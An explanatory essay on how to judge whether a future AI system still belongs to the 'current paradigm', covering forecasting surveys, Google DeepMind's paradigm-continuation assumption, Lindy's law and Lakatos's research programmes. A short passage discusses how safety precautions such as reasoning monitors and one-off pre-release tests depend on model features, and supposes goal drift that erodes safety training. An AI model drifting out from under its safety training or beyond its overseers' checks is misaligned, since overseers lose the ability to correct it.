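# How to decide whether a future AI advance still belongs to the current paradigm

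## Why AI forecasts depend on the phrase "current methods"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can. Researchers disagree about where to draw that line and about when, if ever, a machine will cross it. Many of their forecasts assume that "current methods" or "scaling" will be enough, or that someone must first invent something new. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, discusses whether "existing deep learning architectures" with more data and computing power will be enough, or whether AGI needs "fundamentally new approaches". AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects the arguments that current methods will fall short. Money is also at stake, because predictions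 that AGI is near help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy, as Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*.

Such a forecast is hard to check, even if a system passes the test of AGI that the forecasters agreed on. Someone still has to decide whether its builders used current methods, and two well-informed people can study the same design and disagree.

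### How developers build a frontier system

A frontier system is one of the most capable of its time. The leading companies keep many details of how they build these systems secret, but the main steps are common knowledge.

The core of current methods is a neural network, a long calculation made of simple steps. Each step multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A large network has many billions of weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are noise.

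Gradient descent turns the noise into something useful. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, then moves *w* a small step the other way:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* sets the step size. A procedure called backpropagation finds all these slopes in one pass, and the computer repeats the update a very large number of times.

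The layout of the network is called its architecture. Most leading language models use the transformer, which Google scientists created in 2017, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. Its main operation is attention, in which each position in a text takes a weighted mix of information from other positions. In "the kettle fell off the shelf and it broke", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "kettle".

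The next step is pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If training raises *p* from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from about 1.39 to 0.69. In its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) put the training text at petabyte scale (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

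A pretrained network continues text but does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers tune it. People compare or grade its answers, and developers use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make rewarded outputs more likely, to adjust its weights so that it produces more answers like the ones people preferred. AAAI counted the cost of employing thousands of human graders as a major bottleneck. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to reasoning. The model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer, a program checks that answer (for example, by running tests on code), and training makes the successful chains more likely.

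Finally, developers wrap the model in ordinary software, often called a scaffold, which lets it search, run programs, keep notes or try again after a failure. AAAI's list of tools already included calculators and citation databases.

These parts were developed at very different times, which makes "current" ambiguous. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post on whether AGI needs new ideas, points out that reasoning models and tool use became major advances after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Someone who said in early 2023 that current methods would suffice may now want to count those advances among them, while a critic may want to count them as the missing ideas.

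### Two claims inside one phrase

Forecasters mostly argue about sufficiency claims, which are claims about whether today's methods are enough to reach a stated level of ability. When a system reaches that level, they can't score the argument until somebody has settled an identity claim, which is a claim about whether the new system is the same sort of thing as today's systems.

If the first AI system to reach a predicted level of capability counts as the same kind as today's systems, then current methods were enough. If it counts as a new kind, we learn only that another approach got there first, not that current methods would have failed. A pessimist about current methods who wants to win a bet should therefore predict that the first system to reach that level will be of a new kind. That prediction can be checked once such a system exists, while the claim that current methods can't reach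 the level may never be testable.

A claim that current methods are sufficient for AGI also needs to specify how much computing they can use. A method that needs a million times more computing than anyone can buy is sufficient in principle, but that doesn't help someone forecast whether AGI will arrive by a given date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes whether more scale will keep bringing gains from whether those gains will add up to general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on what might follow AGI, attributes AI's recent success to scaling and suggests that the central question may be whether anyone can sustain it through many more orders of magnitude. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (November 2026) reported that Stanford's long-running study of AI describes scaling as hitting limits.

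People can agree on the facts about an AI system and still be unable to settle a forecast about it. Suppose that in December 2026 Ruth gives an 80% probability that the first system to pass an agreed test will use current methods, and Karim gives 20%. In 2029 a system called Lantern passes, and its builders publish everything. Three quarters of its layers use attention, and the rest are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running summary forward. The builders pretrained it on text and video, tuned it with feedback and reinforcement learning, and used fifty times as much computation as for a 2026 model. Lantern also keeps changing its weights while people use it, so it retains what it learns from one day to the next.

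Ruth sees a deep network and gradient descent, scaled up and with a better memory. Karim answers that the system learns during use, which is what he said was missing in 2026. They agree on every line of the technical report, but neither wrote down a definition of "current methods", and the forecast's outcome depends on that definition. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the answer is yes, Ruth gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Karim gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the answer is no, they swap scores.

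### What the AAAI respondents doubted

The most quoted survey on the subject has the same gap. AAAI conducted it for a study that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. The survey found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in yielding AGI. AAAI took this to suggest "doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient". That conclusion goes further than the responses, because a paradigm can allow for new inventions as well as the scaling up of existing approaches.

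Journalists then restated the result in several ways. Live Science reported it as doubt about scaling large language models, and TechSpot as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to language models in the headline but "existing AI systems" in the text. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes AAAI's phrase correctly, but introduces it as doubt about an approach that relies on predicting the next word. That description covers pretraining but leaves out the later stages of training. Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, gives the broadest version, saying that most respondents believe deep learning alone isn't enough. That reading may come partly from a different part of the survey, where 61.8% of those answering put the share of symbolic techniques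 (those that work with explicit rules and logic) needed for human-level reasoning at half or more.

These differences would matter on the day AGI arrived. The table takes four imaginary routes to it and asks what each would do to the doubt as worded. (A judgement of "unlikely" survives one surprise, strictly speaking, but it loses credit.)

| Route to AGI | More compute and data for current models (TechSpot) | Scaling language models (Live Science) | Scaling "current AI approaches" (AAAI) | Deep learning alone (Brodsky) |
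|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2025 language model, rebuilt with 100 times the compute and data | Counts against the doubt | Counts against it | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| A larger language model plus a training method from 2028 | Leaves it standing | Unclear | Unclear | Counts against it |
| A huge network that learns from video by gradient descent | Leaves it standing | Leaves it standing | Unclear | Counts against it |
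| A language model joined to a symbolic reasoner | Leaves it standing | Leaves it standing | Unclear | Leaves it standing |

AAAI's wording gives the least guidance, because "current AI approaches" could cover almost anything researchers were doing in early 2025. The report describes combining neural networks with symbolic methods as an active area of research, so even the last route might be a current approach. Its chapter on embodied AI presents what it calls a "cartoon view" of the field's history, in which learning in artificial neural networks is one paradigm. The first three routes would all belong to that paradigm.

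Respondents chose which themes to answer, but Live Science and TechSpot both apply the 76% figure to all 475 people. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another AAAI chapter that warns readers about self-selection. If the share for the AGI theme was in that range, about 147 to 261 people answered it, including about 112 to 199 doubters. The sample's tilt towards academics also matters. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, suggested to Barfield that people optimistic about current techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies using them.

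Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues polled 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent. Respondents were less sceptical about "future systems based on a similar technology", but each had to guess how similar. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked experts how concentrated frontier AI would be in 2035, and 46% expected a few actors to control it while 54% expected dozens. CFR interprets this as a split between people who expect scaling to keep paying off and people who expect breakthroughs that make AI cheaper. That is a guess about the respondents' reasons, since someone could expect breakthroughs and still think that only a few companies will be able to afford them.

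### The disagreement at Davos

The best-known people in the field use the phrase no more precisely. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) describes a split at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was on the same side. The heads of two rival companies disagreed with them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Sam Altman of OpenAI was not there, but Kahn cited his view that AI is already slipping past human-level AGI towards superintelligence.

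Hassabis and LeCun differ, though, in how much they think has to change. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade and thought it might take "one or two more breakthroughs", naming continual learning and better long-term memory among the gaps. A Gemini model with both could look a lot like Lantern. LeCun wants a completely different approach, and has founded a company to build models that predict events in the physical world from video. He rules out language models and training on text alone, but that still leaves many deep learning methods available.

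Amodei's Davos predictions are about abilities and dates, with no condition about method. In a remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A*I*, he arrived at 2026 or 2027 by proposing to "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing". That rate already includes the effect of any new ideas along the way, so extrapolating it assumes that more will come. If a company adds continual learning to a language model in 2027 and the result is AGI, Amodei and Hassabis can both say they were right. They differ about timing, but their Davos remarks don't show that they differ about method.

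*Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, a 2017 blog post, made an older and more careful forecast. It predicted that human-level AI, if it came within a century or so, would need a conceptual breakthrough beyond scaling and small changes to deep learning. Its examples of past breakthroughs were neural networks and backpropagation, and it classed particular architectures, such as convolutional networks for images, as minor advances. The transformer, an architecture introduced later that year, would presumably also be minor, so a scaled-up transformer that reached human level would count against the forecast. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is harder to classify because the post's examples include no comparable training method.

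### The order of the task

Examples like these are a good start, but a forecaster needs to decide on the definition's purpose and then its breadth before choosing them, because each decision limits the next. An investor who wants to know whether today's chips will hold their value may reasonably draw the line in a different place from a safety researcher who wants to know whether today's monitoring will still work. The purpose then guides whether the definition covers all large-scale learning and search, only deep networks that learn by gradient descent, or only transformer language models pretrained on text and later tuned.

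Next, the forecaster should set criteria for when two methods count as one paradigm. The forecaster should test them on past changes of technology, where few people still have a stake in the verdict, before turning to hard present cases such as mixed architectures and language models with search and tools attached. Measurement can then show whether an advance continued the earlier trend in performance or broke with it. After that, the forecaster should write the forecasting question, using a date and a list of features in place of the word "current". Finally, a person named in the question should resolve it, using evidence also specified there in advance.

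## Deciding what the verdict is for and how broadly to define the paradigm

Suppose Lantern, the imaginary system Ruth and Karim disagreed about, has just arrived, and three people ask whether it belongs to the paradigm of 2026. The first is a forecaster who extrapolated a trend and wants to know whether it still holds. The second is a safety engineer whose company wrote its precautions for older models. The third has agreed to judge a public argument between two researchers. For each of them, the answer depends on whether a different thing has stayed the same.

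### What has to stay the same for each use

The forecaster needs a stable relation between what developers put in (computing power, data, better algorithms) and the ability that comes out. Developers could replace every layer of the network without invalidating her forecast, as long as the replacement has the same effect as extra computation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report was this kind of forecast. It estimated how much computation AGI would need and how fast "effective" computation (the raw amount multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) was growing. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that progress since 2020 had been measurable in effective computation.

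Cotra's date now looks much too late anyway. She and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, largely because algorithms improved by 200% a year rather than 30%. When John Crox reran Davidson's model with measured figures, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. So a verdict of "same paradigm" supports a forecaster's method of extrapolation, but she can still have the rate badly wrong.

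The safety engineer needs to know whether a new system keeps the features her precautions rely on. If her company tests a model only once, before release, the weights must not change afterwards. If the company uses monitors that read the model's reasoning, that reasoning has to stay in readable text. A new architecture could preserve both features, while a modest change in training could remove one of them. Lantern's weights keep changing in use, so the one-off test no longer covers it, whichever paradigm it is assigned to.

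The judge has to define "current methods" so that the definition separates the two positions in the dispute. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes LeCun as rejecting language models but not deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, as expecting deep learning combined with something else. If a deep network trained on video achieved the advance first, a judge who counted all deep learning as "current methods" would rule against LeCun even though he was right. The judge should take the two positions from what people wrote at the time, since both sides will be tempted to redescribe them later.

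### Google DeepMind's definition

The most explicit definition from a leading developer is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The plan rests on a "current paradigm continuation assumption", which is that today's paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume this partly because they want precautions that developers could put in place at any time, and they think nobody can design those without some idea of how developers will build the AI.

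They define the paradigm as a set of techniques that build on three ideas:

- Scaling up computation and data is important.
- Learning and search are the central mechanisms for turning computation and data into ability.
- Algorithmic innovations matter because they let learning and search use computation and data more efficiently.

Their main examples are large language models and deep reinforcement learning with search at run time, as in the Go program AlphaGo. They also include the tools a model can call and the agents developers build by scaffolding a model, though others dispute whether these belong.

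Shah and colleagues name two objections that, if true, would falsify the assumption. The first is that the paradigm "will hit a wall", with progress slowing to a crawl before AI becomes capable of severe harm. Much of their research would then lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away, and they expect the plan to fail "relatively gracefully". The second is that the field abandons the paradigm for a new one, a paradigm shift in Thomas Kuhn's sense. Many of their plans would then no longer be appropriate, and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach. A safety team most needs to notice this second outcome, so it matters whether they could ever detect it using their definition of the paradigm.

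This definition would rarely place an advance outside the current paradigm. The examples they give of paradigms that would violate the assumption are mind uploading (copying human brains into software) and systems that make minimal use of learning. Both are a long way from what the leading companies are trying. Nearer candidates all seem to fit the definition. A network that learns by some rule other than backpropagation fits because it still turns computation into ability by learning. A vast evolutionary search over computer programs fits even without a neural network, because it is still search. If someone had written the same definition in 2016, the transformer would have counted as an algorithmic innovation within the old paradigm.

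So the clause about algorithmic innovation allows almost any novelty, as long as learning or search stays central and computation stays important. Even those conditions can be hard to apply. Suppose a new method reached AGI with a thousandth of the computation of a 2026 model. Under the definition, that could count as either the end of scaling or the largest efficiency gain in the field's history.

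The clause's breadth is still useful for forecasting, because the track record that Shah and colleagues rely on already contains such innovations. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a period that includes the arrival of the transformer. If the definition kept the algorithms of one year fixed, forecasters could not use this trend to argue that the paradigm will plausibly continue.

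For the safety engineer it isn't, and their own paper shows why. They leave goal drift to future work. This is the risk that a system learns so much while running that its behaviour changes and its earlier safety training no longer holds. They think current models learn too weakly in use for this to matter yet, and that the stronger kind of learning may not arise without "significant architectural innovation". But that would be an algorithmic innovation for learning, so it would fall inside the paradigm as they define it. Their assumption would still hold even though their plan no longer covered the system. They expect to be able to extend many of their techniques to goal drift, but the present plan doesn't include that work.

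The paper's extended abstract has a narrower scope, covering only abilities that foundation models (large models that developers train once and adapt to many uses) gain from learning by gradient descent. That would exclude the evolutionary search but probably not Lantern.

### Christiano's "prosaic AGI"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew the line differently in 2016, calling AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He used this definition to argue that if known techniques might lead to AGI, researchers already had something concrete to make safe and could start before anyone knew the final architecture. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he thought was plenty to justify the work.

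Google DeepMind judges an advance by its mechanism and Christiano by the novelty of its ideas, so an advance can pass either test and fail the other. A new mathematical theory of learning that made training far more efficient would be inside DeepMind's paradigm but would not be prosaic in Christiano's sense. Mind uploading is outside DeepMind's paradigm, but it might count as prosaic on a literal reading, since a technician could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

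Christiano's wording doesn't specify who would judge whether an idea is qualitatively new. The inventors have an interest in saying it is, while their rivals will cite decades-old work as precedent. People who learned the idea as students tend to find it obvious, and later users of the term have noticed that every technique becomes prosaic once it stops being new. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, which was hard to classify under the 2017 forecast, is no easier to classify under Christiano's wording.

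Fixing a date helps with part of this. A panel of people with no stake in the answer could then judge whether a competent researcher at that date, given a two-page description of the method, could have started writing the code without first learning a new concept. By that test, the transformer was probably prosaic in 2016, because researchers already used attention for translation. Judges could still disagree, but over a narrower question than whether the method was novel.

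### Broad, middle and narrow definitions

Three definitions cover most of what people seem to mean by the current paradigm. They differ in how much of a 2026 system a successor must keep to belong to the same paradigm.

| Definition | A system belongs if | Still inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: large-scale learning and search | Most of its ability comes from learning or search that uses large amounts of computation | A vast evolutionary search with no neural network | An uploaded human brain |
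| Middle: deep networks trained by gradient descent | Most of its ability comes from many-layered neural networks whose weights gradient descent has set | A deep network that learns only from video | The evolutionary search |
| Narrow: transformer language models pretrained on text and then tuned | Its core is a transformer that developers pretrained on text and then tuned | A chatbot with a new kind of reward in its tuning | The video network |

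Any system that meets the narrow definition also meets the middle one, and any large system that meets the middle one also meets the broad one. A forecaster whose probabilities fall as the definition widens has therefore made a mistake. Ruth's 80% for "current methods" might be her figure for the middle definition, with 95% for the broad one and 45% for the narrow one. She would then be giving a 35% chance, the difference between 80% and 45%, that the first system to pass will be a deep network of a kind the narrow definition excludes. Karim's 20% might be for the narrow definition, in which case he and Ruth disagree much less than they seemed to.

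The middle definition suits most extrapolation, because the records of computation and performance that forecasters use come largely from deep networks. The safety engineer can start from it too, if she adds a list of the features her precautions depend on. Settling LeCun's dispute with the believers in language models requires the narrow definition. The middle one comes closer to fitting Marcus's position, though someone would have to decide how much "something else" can be added before deep learning no longer supplies most of the ability.

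### Alexander's tree and Lindy's law

How broadly the paradigm is defined also changes how soon to expect a successor. In his Astral Codex Ten essay of May 2026, Alexander lists the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with extra layers between input and output) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots tuned on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought with test-time compute (the computation a model uses while it works on an answer) in 2024.

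Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree. A chatbot shares a recent ancestor with other chatbots and a distant one with everything else that descends from the multi-layer perceptron. Saying that AGI needs a "new paradigm" then means that it will branch off from some ancestor of today's models, and the claim is vague until the speaker says which one. He expects AGI to share at least neural networks with today's models, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning too. Several readers objected that artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, and that brains don't appear to learn by backpropagation.

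He uses Lindy's law to estimate when the next branch will appear. This is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the same month, he explains the reasoning with geysers. If a sign said that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, you wouldn't expect to see it erupt in the next hour, but if the sign said ten minutes ago, you might well wait.

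The arithmetic is short. Suppose a method has lasted *a* years so far and will last *T* years in all. If we are looking at it at no special moment, the share of its life that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The method lasts at least *x* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *x*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*T* is no bigger than *a*/(*a* + *x*). A number picked evenly between 0 and 1 falls at or below *a*/(*a* + *x*) with exactly that probability. So:

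P(the method lasts at least *x* more years) = *a*/(*a* + *x*)

Setting this to one half gives *x* = *a*, so the median remaining life equals the present age. At the 25th percentile, there is a 25% chance that the method's time is over, so the chance of survival is three quarters. That gives 4*a* = 3(*a* + *x*), or *x* = *a*/3. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so their median is nine more years and their 25th percentile is three. Deep learning was sixteen, so its median is sixteen more years and its 25th percentile is a little over five.

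Alexander concludes from these figures that even people who think AGI needs a discovery as big as deep learning should give AGI a 25% chance of arriving within about five years, which is roughly when believers in language models expect it anyway. He doesn't dwell on the rule's 75th percentile, 3*a*, which leaves a 25% chance that nothing as big as the transformer turns up before 2053.

The chance of a successor within four years is 4/(*a* + 4), and it depends heavily on when the clock starts.

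| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance of a successor within four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute (2024) | 2 years | 0.7 years | 2 years | 67% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 20% |

These figures are consistent because each describes a successor of a different size. The 2017 row fits the narrow definition, and the 2010 row fits the middle one. But someone who just says "a new paradigm" hasn't picked a row, and can move between 20% and 67% without noticing. Alexander's start dates vary with the question he is asking. In the essay on sigmoids, he counts from 2019, the start of what people call the scaling era, and gets a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), that the trend in AI progress ends within two years. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's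 forecast, he denied that the 2024 discovery was a "paradigm-busting insight", so the 67% row probably measures something smaller than a paradigm.

### How much weight the rule can bear

The rule uses one past event at each level of the tree. Readers of the essay tried it on earlier dates, and it did badly in both directions. In 2007 the multi-layer perceptron was 40 years old, so the rule would have given a 7% chance (3/43) of a successor by 2010. Alexander's tree has modern deep learning arriving in 2010. In 2018 the transformer was a year old, so the rule would have given an 89% chance of an equally big advance by 2026. By Alexander's account, that advance hasn't come.

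Two misses don't refute the rule because, as defenders in the comments pointed out, it is only meant to be right on average. But it is right on average only if people apply it at random moments. If people write essays about the next paradigm when AI is booming, and AI booms soon after a big discovery, the ages that go into the formula will tend to be too small and the forecasts too early.

Alexander told one reader that he would give recent breakthroughs more weight, because the pace of the field may have changed. That seems sensible, but a forecaster who can use several past events has less reason to rely on the age of the latest one. The six landmarks are about 14 years apart on average. If such discoveries come at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in four years is 1 − *e*^(−4/14), or 25%. Using only the gaps since 2010, which average under five years, gives 58%. Both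 figures count any discovery of the kind listed, large or small, and both would change if Alexander had included backpropagation in the 1980s, as several readers thought he should.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised the formula in 1993. Long before anyone applied it to language models, the physicist Carlton Caves made a deeper objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). If you know that something is under way but not how old it is, you are equally likely to be at any point in its life. The derivation goes wrong once you learn its age, because you should then rule out every shorter lifespan and go back to what you already believed about the longer ones. The formula would give a woman of 90 an even chance of reaching 180, which nobody would accept because we know how long people live.

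Caves concludes that Gott's rule is only fit for things with "no identifiable time scales". His examples include the Chicago White Sox, who hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917. In 1996 the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. Giving every club the same chance each year would have made it 26%. AI research does have identifiable time scales. Shah and colleagues, for instance, draw on a study of whether electricity, chips and data will allow the computation in the largest training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. Knowledge like that should count for more than the transformer's age.

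A forecaster who accepts that there are no time scales still has to choose a distribution. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) proves that if the expected remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law, in which very long lives are rare but not negligible. The steepness of the power law is still open, and "it will last about as long again" can be read in two ways. Under Gott's version, the median remaining life equals the age *a*, but the mean is infinite. If instead the mean remaining life equals the age, the chance of lasting *x* more years is (*a*/(*a* + *x*))², and the chance of a successor to the transformer within four years rises from 31% to 52%. Alexander assumed a power law in the sigmoid essay and said he didn't know what the assumption meant for AI.

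The rule is therefore a fair reply to someone who thinks, for no particular reason, that a new paradigm must be many decades away. But it can't support a forecast where the difference between 20% and 31% matters.

### Whether a new paradigm would mean delay

Alexander's main claim is that even if language models can't become AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is far off, as many people infer. This claim doesn't depend on exact percentages. He argues that a new method might be discovered early and that companies could scale it up quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went on building up computing power, which now exists. He also expects companies to turn to new methods as soon as scaling stops producing improvements. After a few months of confusion, he expects progress to continue from where language models left off, at about the same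 rate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used a related argument against Cotra's forecast, as Alexander recounts in his Astral Codex Ten review. Yudkowsky thought that if deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find something else first. A possible new paradigm adds a second route to AGI. Suppose current methods have a 30% chance of reaching AGI by 2032 and a new paradigm has an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. But someone who becomes convinced that current methods can't work is left with only the second route, so their estimate drops from 44% to 20%. People on both sides of this argument conflate the possibility of a new paradigm, which makes early AGI more likely, with the need for one, which makes it less likely.

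How far back a new paradigm would start depends on whether today's data centres and skills would transfer to it. Alexander thinks they mostly would. Shah and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that companies have invested specifically for the current paradigm, that it would be hard to use the same infrastructure as efficiently for a new one, and that the workforce has trained in the current techniques. They also expect little money for alternatives while current methods keep improving, although they concede that the rising cost of scaling gives companies a reason to look for something cheaper. They offer all this as evidence that the paradigm will last, but it is equally evidence that a replacement would be slow to catch up.

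Readers of Alexander's essay added that the years between the transformer and ChatGPT included a lot of research, much of which had to be done in sequence. One reader also doubted that a new method would appear just when an old one was exhausted. Alexander's tree has no entries between 1967 and 2010.

Alexander expects AI systems that do research to shorten the wait. Thane Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, argues that they wouldn't help in the way people hope. A model trained to do AI research becomes very good at improving models in the ways that researchers improve them now. That speeds up progress with current methods, but leads to unlimited ability only if those methods could already get there. Ruthenis thinks they can't, because unbounded progress of this kind is possible only on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. One weakness in this argument is that a small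 experiment with an unfamiliar architecture is fairly easy to check, by training the model and measuring its loss. AI systems that can run thousands of these experiments might find an alternative to current methods, though they would still miss one whose advantages appear only at great scale.

Alexander's conclusion depends heavily on how quickly developers can scale up a new discovery, as a rough calculation shows. By his own rule, with transformers nine years old, the chance of a discovery as big as the transformer within four years is 31%. If scaling it up takes two years, the discovery has to come within two years for the finished system to arrive within four, and the chance falls to 2/11, or 18%. If only half of such discoveries would be enough for AGI, the chance of reaching AGI this way within four years falls to 9%. With a five-year lag, like the one between the transformer and ChatGPT,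 it is zero.

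## Using Lakatos's hard core to list what must stay the same

The middle definition (deep networks trained by gradient descent) is only one sentence long, but a new system will usually keep some features of its predecessors and drop others. To classify such a system, a judge needs an individuation criterion, a rule for deciding whether two methods belong to the same paradigm. Philosophers of science have argued about such rules since the 1960s, because scientific theories also change in many small ways and occasionally change completely.

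### Kuhn's paradigm

The current use of "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their careers on "normal science", solving puzzles by extending a paradigm, an achievement that their whole field admires, such as Newton's account of the planets. If too many puzzles remain unsolved, the field falls into crisis and may switch to a new paradigm. A paradigm can survive small changes of theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* explains, this lets us distinguish revising a view from rejecting it wholesale.

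Forecasters need the same distinction, but Kuhn used the word "paradigm" too loosely to supply it. Margaret Masterman, a computational linguist who admired his book, counted at least 21 senses of the word in it. Her chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) sorts them into three groups: ways of seeing the world, shared habits and achievements, and concrete tools such as a textbook or a piece of apparatus. An AI advance can change one of these and keep the others. Suppose a company keeps the transformer but sets its weights by simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. Its engineers have kept the tool, and probably the belief that intelligence comes from learning on a huge scale, but they have dropped one of the field's most widely shared habits. Whether they still work in the old paradigm depends on which sense we pick.

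### A planet off course

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a more exact account in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). His unit of analysis was the research programme, a series of theories that share some commitments and differ in the rest. His favourite example was Newton's theory of gravity. The strange motion of Uranus, an episode in that theory's history, illustrates each part of his scheme.

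By the 1830s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated for it. The calculation had two ingredients. One was the programme's hard core, the commitments that its followers keep whatever the results: Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The other was the protective belt, the auxiliary assumptions that turn the core into a prediction, such as how many planets there are, how heavy they are and how light bends on its way to the telescope. The core alone doesn't predict where anything will be tonight. Their reasoning had the form that logicians call *modus tollens*:

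- If the core and the belt are both true, Uranus will be at point X tonight.
- Uranus is not at point X.
- So the core and the belt are not both true.

When a prediction fails, logic doesn't determine whether the hard core or the protective belt is at fault. Lakatos thought that a programme's followers settle this with a rule he called the negative heuristic, which forbids them to treat the failure as refuting the core. They have to change something in the belt instead.

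A second rule, the positive heuristic, is a rough plan for making those changes. Newton started with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, then had both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and later included the planets' pull on one another. He knew that each model was false and roughly how he would replace it. Most of these changes came from the plan rather than from surprising observations. When a planet strays from its predicted orbit, a scientist following the plan would look for an unknown body whose gravity is pulling on it. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a body would have to be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that spot.

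*Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) calls this a textbook case of a progressive programme. In Lakatos's terms, a programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing.

Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun moves round about 43 arcseconds a century faster than his theory allows (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed a hidden planet, called Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. Most astronomers still kept Newton's laws for decades, and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought they were right to do so. They gave up the core only after Einstein's general theory of relativity,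 which has a different law of gravity, explained Mercury's orbit without a hidden planet.

### Two lists for present AI

A forecaster can apply this by writing the core as a short list of commitments that a system must keep, and the belt as a list of changes it may make. She then checks both lists against a period of disappointing results by asking what researchers refused to give up.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) sets a pattern in a neighbouring field, the use of neural networks as models of the brain. It treats that field as a belt of testable hypotheses round a unifying core, and holds that nobody can alter the core without abandoning the programme. At the middle definition, a core for AI in December 2026 might have two commitments:

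1. Neural networks with many layers supply most of the system's ability.
2. Gradient descent has set most of the weights in those networks.

The belt would then allow changes to:

- the architecture, including whether layers use attention, recurrence or something else
- the training data, including a move from text to video or simulated worlds
- the loss or reward
- the amount of computation, and how developers divide it between training and use
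- the time of training, so that weights may go on changing after release
- the software around the network, as long as the network still supplies most of the ability.

If gradient descent also makes the changes to Lantern's weights while people use it, Lantern satisfies this core and Ruth would win her argument with Karim. Lantern's recurrent layers, video data and fifty-fold increase in computation are all in the protective belt.

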